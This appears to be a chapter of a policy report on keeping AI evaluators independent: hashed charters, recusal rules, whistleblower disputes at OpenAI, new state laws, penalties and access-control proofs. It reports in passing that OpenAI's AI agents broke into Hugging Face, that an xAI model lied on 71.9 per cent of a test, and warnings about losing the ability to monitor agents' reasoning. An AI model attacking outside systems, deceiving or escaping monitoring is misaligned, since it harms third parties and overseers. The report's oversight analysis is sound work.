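Some rules can't be public when testing starts. A list of recused graders reveals who owns shares or whose husband has joined the developer, and a developer that knows the threshold for a dangerous ability may aim just below it. Publishing only the hash doesn't keep a short text secret. A team of 12 has only 2¹² = 4,096 possible lists of recused people, so anybody who knows the names and the format can hash all of them in under a second and see which one matches.

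The evaluator can prevent this by adding a salt, a long random number that it keeps secret:

commitment = SHA-256(salt followed by text).

The evaluator publishes the commitment before testing and later reveals the salt and the text, so that anybody can recompute the hash. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), which discusses commitments to AI models, names the two properties that such a scheme needs. The commitment must be hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the text, and binding, so that nobody can later produce a different text that matches it. With a separate salt for each grader, the evaluator could prove that one person was on the list without revealing the others.

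A commitment is worth little unless someone can demand to see the rule behind it, so the charter should say who can, such as an outside auditor bound by confidentiality, and by what date. Secrecy also creates a loophole, because an evaluator could publish commitments to ten different thresholds and reveal only the one that suits the result. Numbering the commitments in one public chain would mostly prevent this, since readers will ask about the nine that were never revealed.

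### A recusal threshold that moved

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator's charter requires graders to step aside if they own more than $10,000 of the builder's shares. One grader owns $40,000 but stays on the team. Testing runs from 6 to 24 April. On 28 April the evaluator raises the limit to $50,000, and on 12 May it states in a published report that all its graders complied with the charter.

| | Version 3 | Version 4 |
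|---|---|---|
| Outside timestamp | 1 March | 28 April |
| Author | Head of evaluations | Head of evaluations |
| Approver | Independent board member | Head of evaluations |
| Reason | Yearly review | Share prices have risen |
| Recusal limit | $10,000 | $50,000 |

The full record disproves the evaluator's claim of compliance, although a reader who sees only the $50,000 limit on its website in May will find nothing wrong. If the report carries the hash of version 4, the timestamp shows that the evaluator adopted this version four days after testing ended. If it carries the hash of version 3, the limit in that version is $10,000. The evaluator can't backdate version 4 to March without a timestamp from March. The record also shows that the same person wrote and approved the looser rule, which is itself a reason for suspicion.

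The record doesn't show why the limit changed. Share prices may really have risen, and a limit of $10,000 may have begun to exclude half the team. The record also doesn't show whether the head of evaluations had seen the scores by 28 April, or whether the grader's marks were biased. The most important fact, the size of the holding, comes from the grader. If the grader had declared $4,000 instead of $40,000, nobody would have needed to change the rule, and every hash would still match. If the report didn't disclose that figure, readers would see that the limit had moved but not who benefited.

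The charter could prevent most such cases with a clause that keeps each evaluation under the version in force when it began, unless a later version is stricter. An evaluator that needs an exception can then grant a waiver for one person and disclose it. The clause doesn't help if the evaluator loosens the rule on 5 April, the day before testing, when it already knows who will be on the team. Readers should therefore check for changes made shortly before an evaluation as well as during it.

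### Anthropic's footnote of May 2025

Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy with roughly that timing. The policy included a set of protections called ASL-3, meant partly to prevent theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the people its ASL-3 security had to withstand. Before that, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor in its version history. Eight days after the amendment, the company launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections.

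The next day, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025) that the standard no longer covered employees with any access to systems that process the weights. Greenblatt doubted that this was a small change, since outsiders didn't know how many employees had such access, and accused Anthropic of weakening the standard at the last minute so that it could meet its own requirements.

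In Anthropic's defence, it publicly numbered, dated and described the change, which is more than many evaluators do for their charters. Anthropic also said it chose to launch the model under ASL-3 before it was sure the model needed that standard, so the old footnote may not have blocked a release. But the version history shows only what changed and when. To judge whether the change was minor, readers would need to know how many employees it covered.

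The objection came a day after the launch because outsiders have to notice such edits for themselves. Some now do so systematically, such as the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies on a public dashboard called Watchtower, as Gallagher describes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Forlini also used archived copies to catch the changes to Astra's scores. For long public documents, archives and a few persistent readers already catch many of the edits that a transparency log would record. They are less reliable for an evaluator's charter, because an archive may not have copied it in the right week.

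### What evaluators publish now

No AI evaluator appears to publish a hash of its conflict-of-interest charter. SecureBio comes closest to a proper version history, promising to update its principles openly and keep a "time-stamped changelog". The principles don't mention hashes or outside timestamps, so readers will have to trust the dates.

Versioning is further along for evaluation results. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* describes a public collection that ties each score to its source and to a dated snapshot. Nobody edits old entries, and corrections appear in a later snapshot. Under such a system, the score that OpenAI first gave for a rival's model would have stayed visible next to its two replacements. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluation Cards* that the collection holds more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. They leave commitments made before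 a test to separate registration systems, because the collection draws on what evaluators have already published. They also found that 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, test and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, and hashing a plan won't help much if the plan leaves out the settings.

*PRML*, free software from a one-person company in Estonia, is one attempt to build such a registration system. Before a test starts, it hashes nine fields that describe the evaluation, including the metric, threshold, dataset and random seed, and obtains an outside timestamp. Users can also copy the hash to Rekor, a public transparency log. Anyone can then run a check that returns "pass", "fail" or "tampered". When stricter rules disqualified the project's own flagship record, the developer left it on display.

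PRML can't yet link a registered plan to the run that is supposed to have followed it. Its developer was seeking $13,000 to build that feature and had raised nothing at the time of the appeal. The gap is serious because an evaluator could run the test privately, register a plan to match the score, and then rerun the test. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) addresses the problem by disclosing that three of its training runs came before its plan was frozen and ten came after. Outside evaluators can do better if the model's builder gives them access only once the plan is in the log, since both sides then have evidence of the order of events.

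### What a fixed text leaves open

A company can keep its rules unchanged and still not follow them. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Nobody disputed that the rule existed that week, so a hash proving it would not have helped.

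Companies can also argue about what their rules mean. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, critics said that its framework required safeguards against misalignment that the company hadn't shown to be in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. Here too both sides had the same text, but Gallagher notes that they lacked an independent body to decide the question before the release.

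A complete record also doesn't stop a company from weakening its rules openly. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped the commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, after finding that Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability and after another of its models had broken into Hugging Face. An incident like that is a good reason to revise the rules, but a company also has the most to gain from softer rules at that point. If the company published what the old version would have required for the same model, readers could judge whether it was responding to the incident or loosening the rules for its own benefit.

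Proper approval is similarly hard to prove. A valid signature shows only that somebody used the approver's key, which an assistant with the password could have done. Requiring a second signature from outside the evaluation team would make a hasty change harder, and the record would show if that signature was missing. The record still wouldn't show whether the second signer had read the charter before signing.

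## Enforcement by declaration, review and legal penalty

A charter has no effect until somebody applies it, even if every version is hashed and public. Procedural enforcement relies on people to apply it, and each of its five steps requires someone to act against their own interest.

| Step | Who must act | What it may cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The grader | A place on the evaluation, or the shares |
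| Ruling | A manager or ethics officer | A skilled grader, a deadline or a contract |
| Report | A colleague | A friendship, a promotion or a job |
| Inspection | The organisation under inspection | Its reputation, since it has to hand over evidence against itself |
| Penalty | An employer or public authority | A valued employee, a scarce evaluator or years in court |

### Interests that nobody declares

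Nobody knows how often AI graders fail to declare an interest, because there is no independent list to compare with their declarations. Medicine has such a list. Under a 2010 law, American drug and device makers report their payments to doctors, and the government publishes them in a database called Open Payments.

*Financial Conflicts of Interest Among Oncologist Authors of Reports of Clinical Drug Trials* (Wayant, Turner and colleagues, 2018) compared this database with cancer specialists' disclosures in their articles. About a third of the specialists had not fully disclosed payments from the company that sponsored the trial.

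*Accuracy of Conflict-of-Interest Disclosures Reported by Physicians* (Okike, Kocher and colleagues, 2009) compared payments published by five makers of artificial hips and knees with the disclosures surgeons made for a large orthopaedic conference. The surgeons had disclosed 245 of 344 payments, or 71 per cent. They disclosed 79 per cent of the payments directly related to their presentations, but only about half of the rest. When asked why they had left payments out, surgeons most often said the payments had nothing to do with their presentations.

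Many of those surgeons may have been sincere, but they were judging whether their own income was relevant, as graders do under AEF-1's general duty to disclose. This is a good reason to require graders to declare every tie to an AI developer, even those they consider irrelevant.

The medical rates may not carry over to AI. Evaluation teams are small, so a colleague may well know that somebody used to work at OpenAI. But a journalist might look up a payment that a doctor omitted, and there is almost no risk of that with a grader's undeclared shares. Illinois will soon require large developers to tell the state who owns 5 per cent or more of a privately held company, but hardly any grader owns that much.

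A private developer has its own register of shareholders. An evaluator could ask it to confirm which members of the evaluation team hold shares or options, and whether any have applied for a job there. The developer would have to be willing to answer, and team members would have to agree to the check when they joined.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Even if graders declare every conflict of interest, readers still have to decide how much to discount the result, and the disclosure may change how the graders behave.

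Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested both effects in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Some participants guessed how much money was in a jar of coins seen briefly from a distance. Others studied the jar up close and advised them. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high.

Advisers with an incentive to be accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who gained from a high guess suggested about $20 when the guesser didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 when the guesser did. Guessers who knew discounted the advice, but by too little to offset the extra exaggeration, so they did worse than guessers who didn't know.

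The researchers suggest that advisers may give higher advice to offset the discount they expect, and that they may also feel a warning has made exaggeration fair. Both reasons could apply to a grader who has disclosed shares in a developer and then has to settle fifty doubtful answers. Readers of the report are in much the same position as the guessers, since they can't tell from "one grader owns shares" whether to take one point off the score or ten.

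AI evaluators have more to lose than the advisers in this experiment, who were strangers in a laboratory. An evaluator publishes under its own name and will probably want the same readers to trust its next report. This should weaken the temptation to exaggerate, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

The advisers also could not avoid their conflict, because the experimenters had assigned it to them. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that conflicted with good advice. The advisers were more likely to turn it down if they would have to disclose it. The researchers' explanation is that people dislike looking biased and would rather have nothing to disclose.

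The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that disclosure will work for conflicts people can avoid. A grader who must disclose shares, job talks and consulting fees has a reason to sell the shares, postpone the talks and refuse the fees. The duty works best if graders know about it before they acquire the interest. An evaluation organization can't easily give up its access to developers' models, so disclosing that dependence may only make its staff feel they have done enough.

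### The person who rules

Once a grader has declared an interest, someone has to decide between recusal, closer supervision and no action. This should be someone outside the project, because a project manager also has a deadline to meet.

Rulings are also hard to compare. A manager might remove a junior grader for owning $5,000 of shares and a month later let the team's only virus expert keep $50,000 of them. There may be a good reason for the difference, but if nobody writes it down, the next manager can't follow it and the junior grader can't challenge it. An evaluation organisation could keep a file of rulings with the reasons for each, and publish each year how many interests its staff declared and how many led to a recusal. Outsiders could then question an organisation that had approved all 40 of its declared interests.

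### The OpenAI dismissals

If a grader doesn't declare a conflict of interest, enforcement depends mostly on colleagues noticing and reporting it. They may have to tell someone outside the company, which can conflict with its confidentiality rules. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such a case.

Around the start of that month, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the company's investigation of how its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was also the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside organisations that examined the same incident.

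OpenAI said it dismissed the three employees because they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carried NPR's report, the company also said that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond work with an outside evaluation group.

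Korbak and Balesni describe it differently. Korbak says the only reason OpenAI gave him, and only verbally, was the way he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean OpenAI suspected him of leaking company secrets, which he denies doing.

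In an account that doesn't involve evaluators, Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it. She also says that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

The most detailed account of the investigation is a Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI began looking for the source of a story about the design of its Astra model, which a news site had published on 1 September. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set messages to disappear in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood, and METR had hired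 him as a contractor to help read the logs of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from it.

Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the news site, and all three researchers deny ever sharing any outside the company. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said Wang's access to the inbox was not itself a problem.

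Little more has become clear since then. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders referred on 9 October to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, but didn't say what it was. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that on 29 October twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They set a deadline of 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

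Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. This doesn't seem to have happened so far. Later in October the company announced the results of a pilot with METR and Redwood, and in November it named its embedded assessors. This is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's policy on evaluators, but it doesn't show why the company dismissed the three.

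Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* points out that a company that had retaliated against its staff would have strong reasons not to admit it, and that an employee who had leaked a secret would have strong reasons to deny it. Neither side's denial is worth much as evidence. The disappearing messages make this worse, because they could have confirmed or disproved the suspicion.

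Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. He is a party to the dispute, but the effect is plausible whichever account is correct. Staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell how to avoid it, so their safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible.

OpenAI could have avoided some of this with clearer procedures. Korbak wants companies to write rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules could name the approved channels, require both sides to keep their messages, and list the subjects that are off limits. An employee accused of a breach should get the reasons in writing and be able to appeal to a body outside management, such as a board committee, which could see confidential evidence that the public can't.

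### Legal protection for people who report

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) forbids AI developers to retaliate when an employee who works on the risk of serious safety incidents reports a danger or violation. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act.

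The Act's protection covers only reports to the state's emergency management agency, its attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, and colleagues with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Outside evaluators are not on the list, so an employee in Korbak's position who told METR about a problem could not rely on this section.

Developers have some reason to want this limit, since a report to a government agency is less likely to reach a competitor. But an evaluator is often the first outsider who could understand the problem. Legislators could add to the list the auditor the developer hires under the Act, at least for information the auditor already has a right to see.

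Large developers must also let employees report anonymously inside the company, with monthly updates on the investigation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that this goes beyond California's protections, and that New York's comparable law has no whistleblower protections. California is stronger in one respect, because employees covered by its 2025 law on advanced AI can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, according to Wilson Sonsini. A lawsuit would be slow and expensive, but unlike an open letter, it can lead a court to order the company to produce evidence.

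The Illinois rule applies to developers, so it doesn't protect a grader at an evaluation firm who reports that the firm's director secretly owns shares. California's AB 1405 fills this gap for registered auditors by forbidding them to retaliate against employees who blow the whistle.

### What an inspector can see

An outside inspector should need less courage than a colleague, but still depends on the inspected organisation for most of the evidence. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and accused it of obstructing his investigation. According to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and some redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively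 and has published a technical report and an independent one. No court has tested the allegations yet. If they are true, even an official with subpoena power had trouble getting the records, and most inspectors of AI companies lack that power.

The members of Congress make a similar complaint in their letter. They say that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the attack about poor monitoring of models during tests, and that OpenAI left this out of its reply to an earlier congressional letter. The members learned of the warnings from The New York Times. An inspector who only sends questions will mostly learn what the company chooses to mention.

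Evaluators also need to be inspected, and Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" to do this, modelled on the nonprofit body that inspects American accounting firms. The government would approve its standards, and the body could punish a bad auditor by withdrawing accreditation. Such a body could also check declarations at random, which may work better than waiting for reports.

To see why, suppose that 100 graders have a conflict and 71 declare it, the same rate as among the orthopaedic surgeons. Of the other 29, colleagues know about a third, report half of those they know about, and the inquiry confirms four out of five reports. It then uncovers

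29 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 4/5 ≈ 4

of the hidden conflicts. If the inspector instead checked one in five declarations against complete financial and employment records, it would expect to find about six, without anyone having to inform on a colleague. Apart from the 71 per cent, these rates are invented, and no inspector has complete records. Checks of this kind also can't find friendships, so they would have to supplement reports from colleagues.

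### What the new laws require

Until 2026, American law barely addressed the independence of people who assess AI. Several states have since passed laws on it, and Illinois's is the most demanding. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with mandatory audits starting a year later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It applies to developers that build the most advanced models and have yearly revenue above $500 million.

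Such a developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. It may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor's report has to name everyone who took part, describe how the firm manages conflicts, and list any conflicts those people have. The lead auditor must sign it.

The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest". A firm that owns shares in the developer clearly has one. It is less clear whether Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would bar it from auditing Anthropic. The ban refers to the audit firm, while individual auditors only have to appear in the list of conflicts. An auditor could therefore own shares in the developer and still work on the audit if the report disclosed it. The ban doesn't mention competitors or former employers, and there is no cooling-off period.

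The published report should at least tell readers about these conflicts. The developer publishes it and may redact it only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. An auditor's shareholding would be hard to fit under any of the first four grounds, though a privacy law might sometimes apply. The developer may also redact the copy it gives the attorney general, which makes it hard for the attorney general to judge whether the redactions were justified.

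California has taken a different approach by setting rules for assessors without requiring developers to hire one. SB 813, approved on 9 September 2026, creates an official designation for "independent verification organizations". GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. By 1 January 2028 a state agency must write criteria for the designation, and must consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the party it assesses. An organisation may charge market rates but may not accept pay that depends on the result. It must report relevant changes in its funding each year.

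The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, with conflicts of interest among the grounds it considers. Developers have some incentive to use a designated organisation, because a court may consider an audit under the state's standards in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from AI companies. Those engineers know the technology, but they will also help set the criteria for the people who assess their employers.

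AB 1405, the companion law, covers audits that check whether an AI system's internal controls comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register before selling these audits in California. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. They must also refuse an audit if they have an interest or relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general.

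Earlier versions of the bill barred auditors from working for the audited company in the 12 months before or after an audit. The final summary doesn't include either ban. This probably makes it easier to find auditors, but someone could now leave a developer in March and audit it in April unless the agency or a court considered that an impairing relationship. Licensed accountants are exempt from the law's independence rules under certain conditions, because the state's accountancy board already regulates them.

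Connecticut's pilot is the smallest of these schemes. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a law passed in May 2026 lets the state choose up to five expert-led organisations to assess AI systems against standards the state sets. Developers therefore can't pick whichever firm they like.

The European Union relies on a voluntary code backed by a law. Companies that sign its Code of Practice agree to have independent outside evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. The code allows exceptions, including for a company that searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator. That exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help the field grow.

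The EU's rules for its own advisers are stricter. A scientific panel helps the EU's AI Office supervise general-purpose models and can alert it to serious risks. Under the AI Act, panel members must be independent of every AI provider and must publish a declaration of their interests. These rules cover competitors and individual experts, which the Illinois ban does not.

| Measure | Main rule on independence | Who checks | Date of effect |
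|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No financial interest between developer and auditor | Attorney general | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Assessors manage conflicts and are free from the assessed party's control | Government Operations Agency | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No job talks during an audit, and no interest likely to impair it | The same agency | 1 January 2029 |
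| Connecticut HB 5222 | State chooses up to five organisations | The state | Passed in May 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent outside evaluators, with exceptions | AI Office | AI Act duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| EU scientific panel | Independent of AI providers, with public declarations | AI Office | August 2025 |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Assessors need a federal licence | Commerce Department | Proposal only |

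The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require an assessment of large developers every six months. The Commerce Department would license the assessors, so an organisation with a serious conflict of interest could lose its right to do the work. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Without licensing, new evaluators could start sooner, but no official would have checked their independence first. Both bills may change a great deal before either becomes law.

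Most of the state rules concern compliance audits rather than tests of a model. An auditor under the Illinois law checks whether the developer follows its published safety framework and the Act's other requirements. SecureBio's tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would probably not count as such an audit. For these tests, the developer only has to publish how far third parties were involved. The evaluators whose conflicts matter most for a release decision may therefore remain largely outside the new rules, unless they seek California's voluntary designation.

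### Penalties and what they deter

In Illinois, a developer that does not get the required independent audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalty probably also applies to a developer that knowingly hires an auditor with a forbidden interest. Only the attorney general can bring the case. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who hides a conflict, although the developer has a reason to ask about conflicts before signing the contract.

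For a penalty to deter a company that cares only about money, it has to exceed the gain from the breach divided by the chance of getting caught. Suppose a lenient auditor saves a developer from a delay that would cost $20 million, and the state discovers one such breach in four. The penalty would have to be more than

$20 million / 0.25 = $80 million.

The maximum in Illinois for a first violation is one eightieth of that. Under the EU's AI Act, fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3 per cent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the limit would be $300 million. But the fine is for breaking the Act, and falling short of the voluntary code doesn't automatically do that.

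Companies also care about their reputation and how a scandal would affect their staff and customers, so a small fine can still matter if it comes with a public finding. Removal from California's register could put an auditor out of business, a much stronger threat than a fine, and the agency may hesitate to use it because it is so severe. If only three organisations can test for a particular danger, removing one leaves fewer checks on developers. Suspending an auditor from work on one developer, or ordering it to repeat the evaluation at its own expense, would be easier and might therefore deter more.

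Evaluators can use smaller penalties too. A grader who forgot to mention $500 of shares might get a warning, while one who lied about $50,000 should probably lose their job. In both cases, someone else should recheck the grader's work, since punishing the grader doesn't correct the scores.

### Decisions that need a person

Some decisions need someone who can ask questions, even though human procedure is slow and depends on reluctant people. If Wang's account is right, a log would have shown an employee opening an executive's email without a current reason, but not that the company had given her the access, that she had asked for it to be removed, or that she had reported her mistake. A phone's settings can show that messages disappear but not what they contained. Someone has to hear the explanation and check it with the people involved. OpenAI may have done this and reached a different conclusion,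 but the public can't tell.

A declaration form can record that a grader has a friend at the developer, but someone who knows the people involved can find out whether the two have dinner every week or met at a conference three years ago. They can also tell whether the friend worked on the model and would suffer from a bad result.

Someone can pressure a grader without doing anything forbidden that could be detected. For example, a product manager might ask a grader three times in one afternoon whether she is sure about a failed test. Each question is reasonable on its own, and answering it may improve the evaluation. A colleague in the room will probably still recognise the pressure, and a supervisor can tell the manager to put further questions in writing.

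People can also make exceptions that a fixed rule would forbid. For example, a model might start helping users make a dangerous virus when the only available expert left the developer ten months ago and the cooling-off period is a year. A sensible official would let the expert start at once, with a second reviewer and disclosure in the report.

The same discretion lets an official excuse a friend or a profitable client. Whoever grants an exception should therefore have no stake in the evaluation, and the reasons should be on record before anyone sees the score. An evaluator could also set an expiry date for each exception, so that somebody has to justify it again when the emergency is over.

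## Enforcement by software and formal proof

Software grants no quiet exceptions. It puts the director's friend through the same test as a new recruit, and it can check every grader on every evaluation at almost no cost. It can enforce a rule in three ways:

- Blocking stops a forbidden act before it happens. When an engineer from the model team tries to open the withheld test questions, the file server refuses.
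- Detection finds the act afterwards. Every night, a program compares the people who changed the model's code with the people who opened the test questions, and reports any name on both lists.
- Proof covers acts that nobody has tried yet. A program searches every possible combination of people, roles and models, and either finds one in which the rules let somebody grade their own model or shows that none exists.

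Software can block a conflicted evaluator's access only if the conflict is recorded in time. If a grader's husband joins the developer on Tuesday and she declares it on Friday, the software could not have blocked her on Wednesday, but a detection program can still list the files she opened in between. A mistaken block also does more damage than a mistaken alert, because it can halt an evaluation the night before a deadline. A formal proof covers only the written rules, and the file server may not follow them.

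### Three models from computer security

Static separation of duties is the simplest of the standard models. If B is the set of builders and G the set of graders, then

B ∩ G = ∅,

which means that nobody belongs to both. A company can enforce this through staff accounts, by never giving one account permission both to train models and to grade them. But the formula covers only the roles people hold now. An engineer who moves from the model team to the test team in October could grade the model she finished in September.

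Separation per object closes this gap by keeping a list for each model *m*:

B(m) ∩ G(m) = ∅ for every model m.

Here B(m) contains everyone who ever helped to build *m*, so the engineer can grade other models but never that one. B(m) should also include anyone who worked on an earlier model or dataset that went into *m*. On its own, this formula would let an engineer who helped build one of the company's models grade another, even though the same executive and the same share price depend on both. A company with enough staff could apply both formulas.

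David Brewer and Michael Nash published a third model in 1989. It describes the "Chinese Wall" in financial firms, a barrier that keeps a consultant who has seen one client's secrets away from the files of that client's competitors. The model sorts companies into classes of competitors. If H(p) is the set of companies whose files person *p* has already opened, then *p* may open the files of company *c* only if

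for every h in H(p): h = c or class(h) ≠ class(c).

A new grader can start with any developer. Once she has opened OpenAI's files, the software blocks her from Anthropic's and Google's but not from a hospital's. She could then leak OpenAI's secrets by leaving notes in the hospital's folder for a colleague who works on Anthropic. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule that nobody may write to one company's files while able to read another company's confidential files.

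Under this rule, an AI evaluator with twelve graders could serve only four developers if each needed three, and only a new recruit could replace a grader who resigned. A time limit makes the rule more practical. If H(p) counts only the past 12 months, the formula becomes a cooling-off period.

Brewer and Nash also designed their rule to protect secrets, not to prevent bias. A grader who has tested OpenAI's model isn't necessarily unfair to Anthropic's, and using the same graders for both helps make the comparison fair. As a conflict-of-interest policy, the rule makes most sense for people who have worked inside a developer, and much less for those who only ran tests from outside.

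### The recusal rule as a program

The Python program below combines the rules on building the model, owning shares and past employment. It needs a log of who contributed to the model, each grader's share declarations, and the date each grader left the developer.

```python
def eligible(person, model, day):
    shares = declared_shares(person, day)   # None if no declaration
    left = last_day_at_builder(person)      # None if unknown
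    return (shares == 0
            and left is not None
            and (day - left).days >= 365
            and person not in contributors(model))

def accept(report, model):
    days = (report.first_day, report.last_day)
    team = people_who_opened(report.test_files)
    clear = {p for p in team
             if all(eligible(p, model, d) for d in days)}
    signed = {p for p in clear if valid_signature(p, report)}
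    return (clear == team
            and len(signed) >= 2
            and report.charter_hash == charter_hash_on(report.first_day))
```

The `eligible` test passes a grader who has declared a holding of zero, left the developer at least a year ago and did not contribute to the model. Anyone who never worked there is given a leaving date far in the past. A grader who has not made a declaration fails, because the missing value is recorded as `None`, not zero.

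The `accept` test determines whether a report may go out. It checks everyone who opened the test files, not only the signers, because a grader with a conflict could otherwise do the work and let others sign. It checks them on the first and last day of testing, so it catches a declared conflict that arose partway through and still exists at the end. It also requires signatures from two eligible graders and the hash of the charter in force when testing began.

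Suppose three invented graders apply to work on an evaluation that runs from 1 to 12 June 2026.

| | Ana | Boris | Carmen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions to the model | None | None | None |
| Declared shares, including family | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Last day at the developer | Never worked there | 1 November 2025 | Never worked there |
| Result of the test | Eligible | Not eligible | Eligible |
| Undeclared interest | None | None | Husband owns $40,000 of shares |

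When Boris asks for the questions, the file server runs `eligible` and refuses him because he accurately reported that he left only 212 days before. Ana and Carmen do the work and sign the report, and `accept` returns "True", although one of them left out her husband's shares. "No recorded conflict" would be a more accurate label for the program's answer than "eligible".

The program becomes more useful once an undisclosed holding is discovered. Suppose the evaluator learns of the husband's holding in September from the developer's shareholder register. It enters the holding with its original purchase date and reruns the program on every past report. Within seconds it has a list of the evaluations Carmen should not have worked on, and can start to recheck her marks.

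### Proofs about the rules

The eligibility test can be proved correct by checking every case, because it depends on only five yes-or-no facts: whether a share declaration exists, whether the declared holding is zero, whether a leaving date exists, whether a year has passed, and whether the person contributed to the model. A computer can run all 2⁵ = 32 combinations and confirm that only one returns "True".

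A real company has too many people, files and roles for that, so it needs a language that makes rules easier to analyse. Amazon's open-source language Cedar is one. As *AutoCedar* (2026) explains, each Cedar rule permits or forbids an action by certain people on certain things, with optional conditions. The ban on grading one's own model takes two lines:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"grade", resource)
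when { resource.builders.contains(principal) };
```

In a Cedar rule, the "principal" is the person and the "resource" is the model. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a single matching "forbid" overrides every "permit", according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024). If a "forbid" rule bars builders from grading their own models, a project leader can't get around it by adding a permission. The leader would have to delete the rule, and the deletion would show up in the version record.

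Cedar's tools can also compare two versions of a policy. They turn both into logical formulas and pass them to a solver, a program that searches for a request that one version allows and the other refuses. If the solver proves that no such request exists, the versions are equivalent for every possible person and model. In the earlier example, comparing the two texts would show only that the share limit rose from $10,000 to $50,000. The solver would show what kind of person benefits by producing a case such as a grader with $40,000 of shares, whom only the new version allows.

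The language's design has been checked unusually thoroughly. *Cedar* (2024) reports that the designers modelled it in Lean, a system for computer-checked proofs, and proved that it has important properties. But customers run a separate program written in Rust, and a bug in that program could still give the wrong person access.

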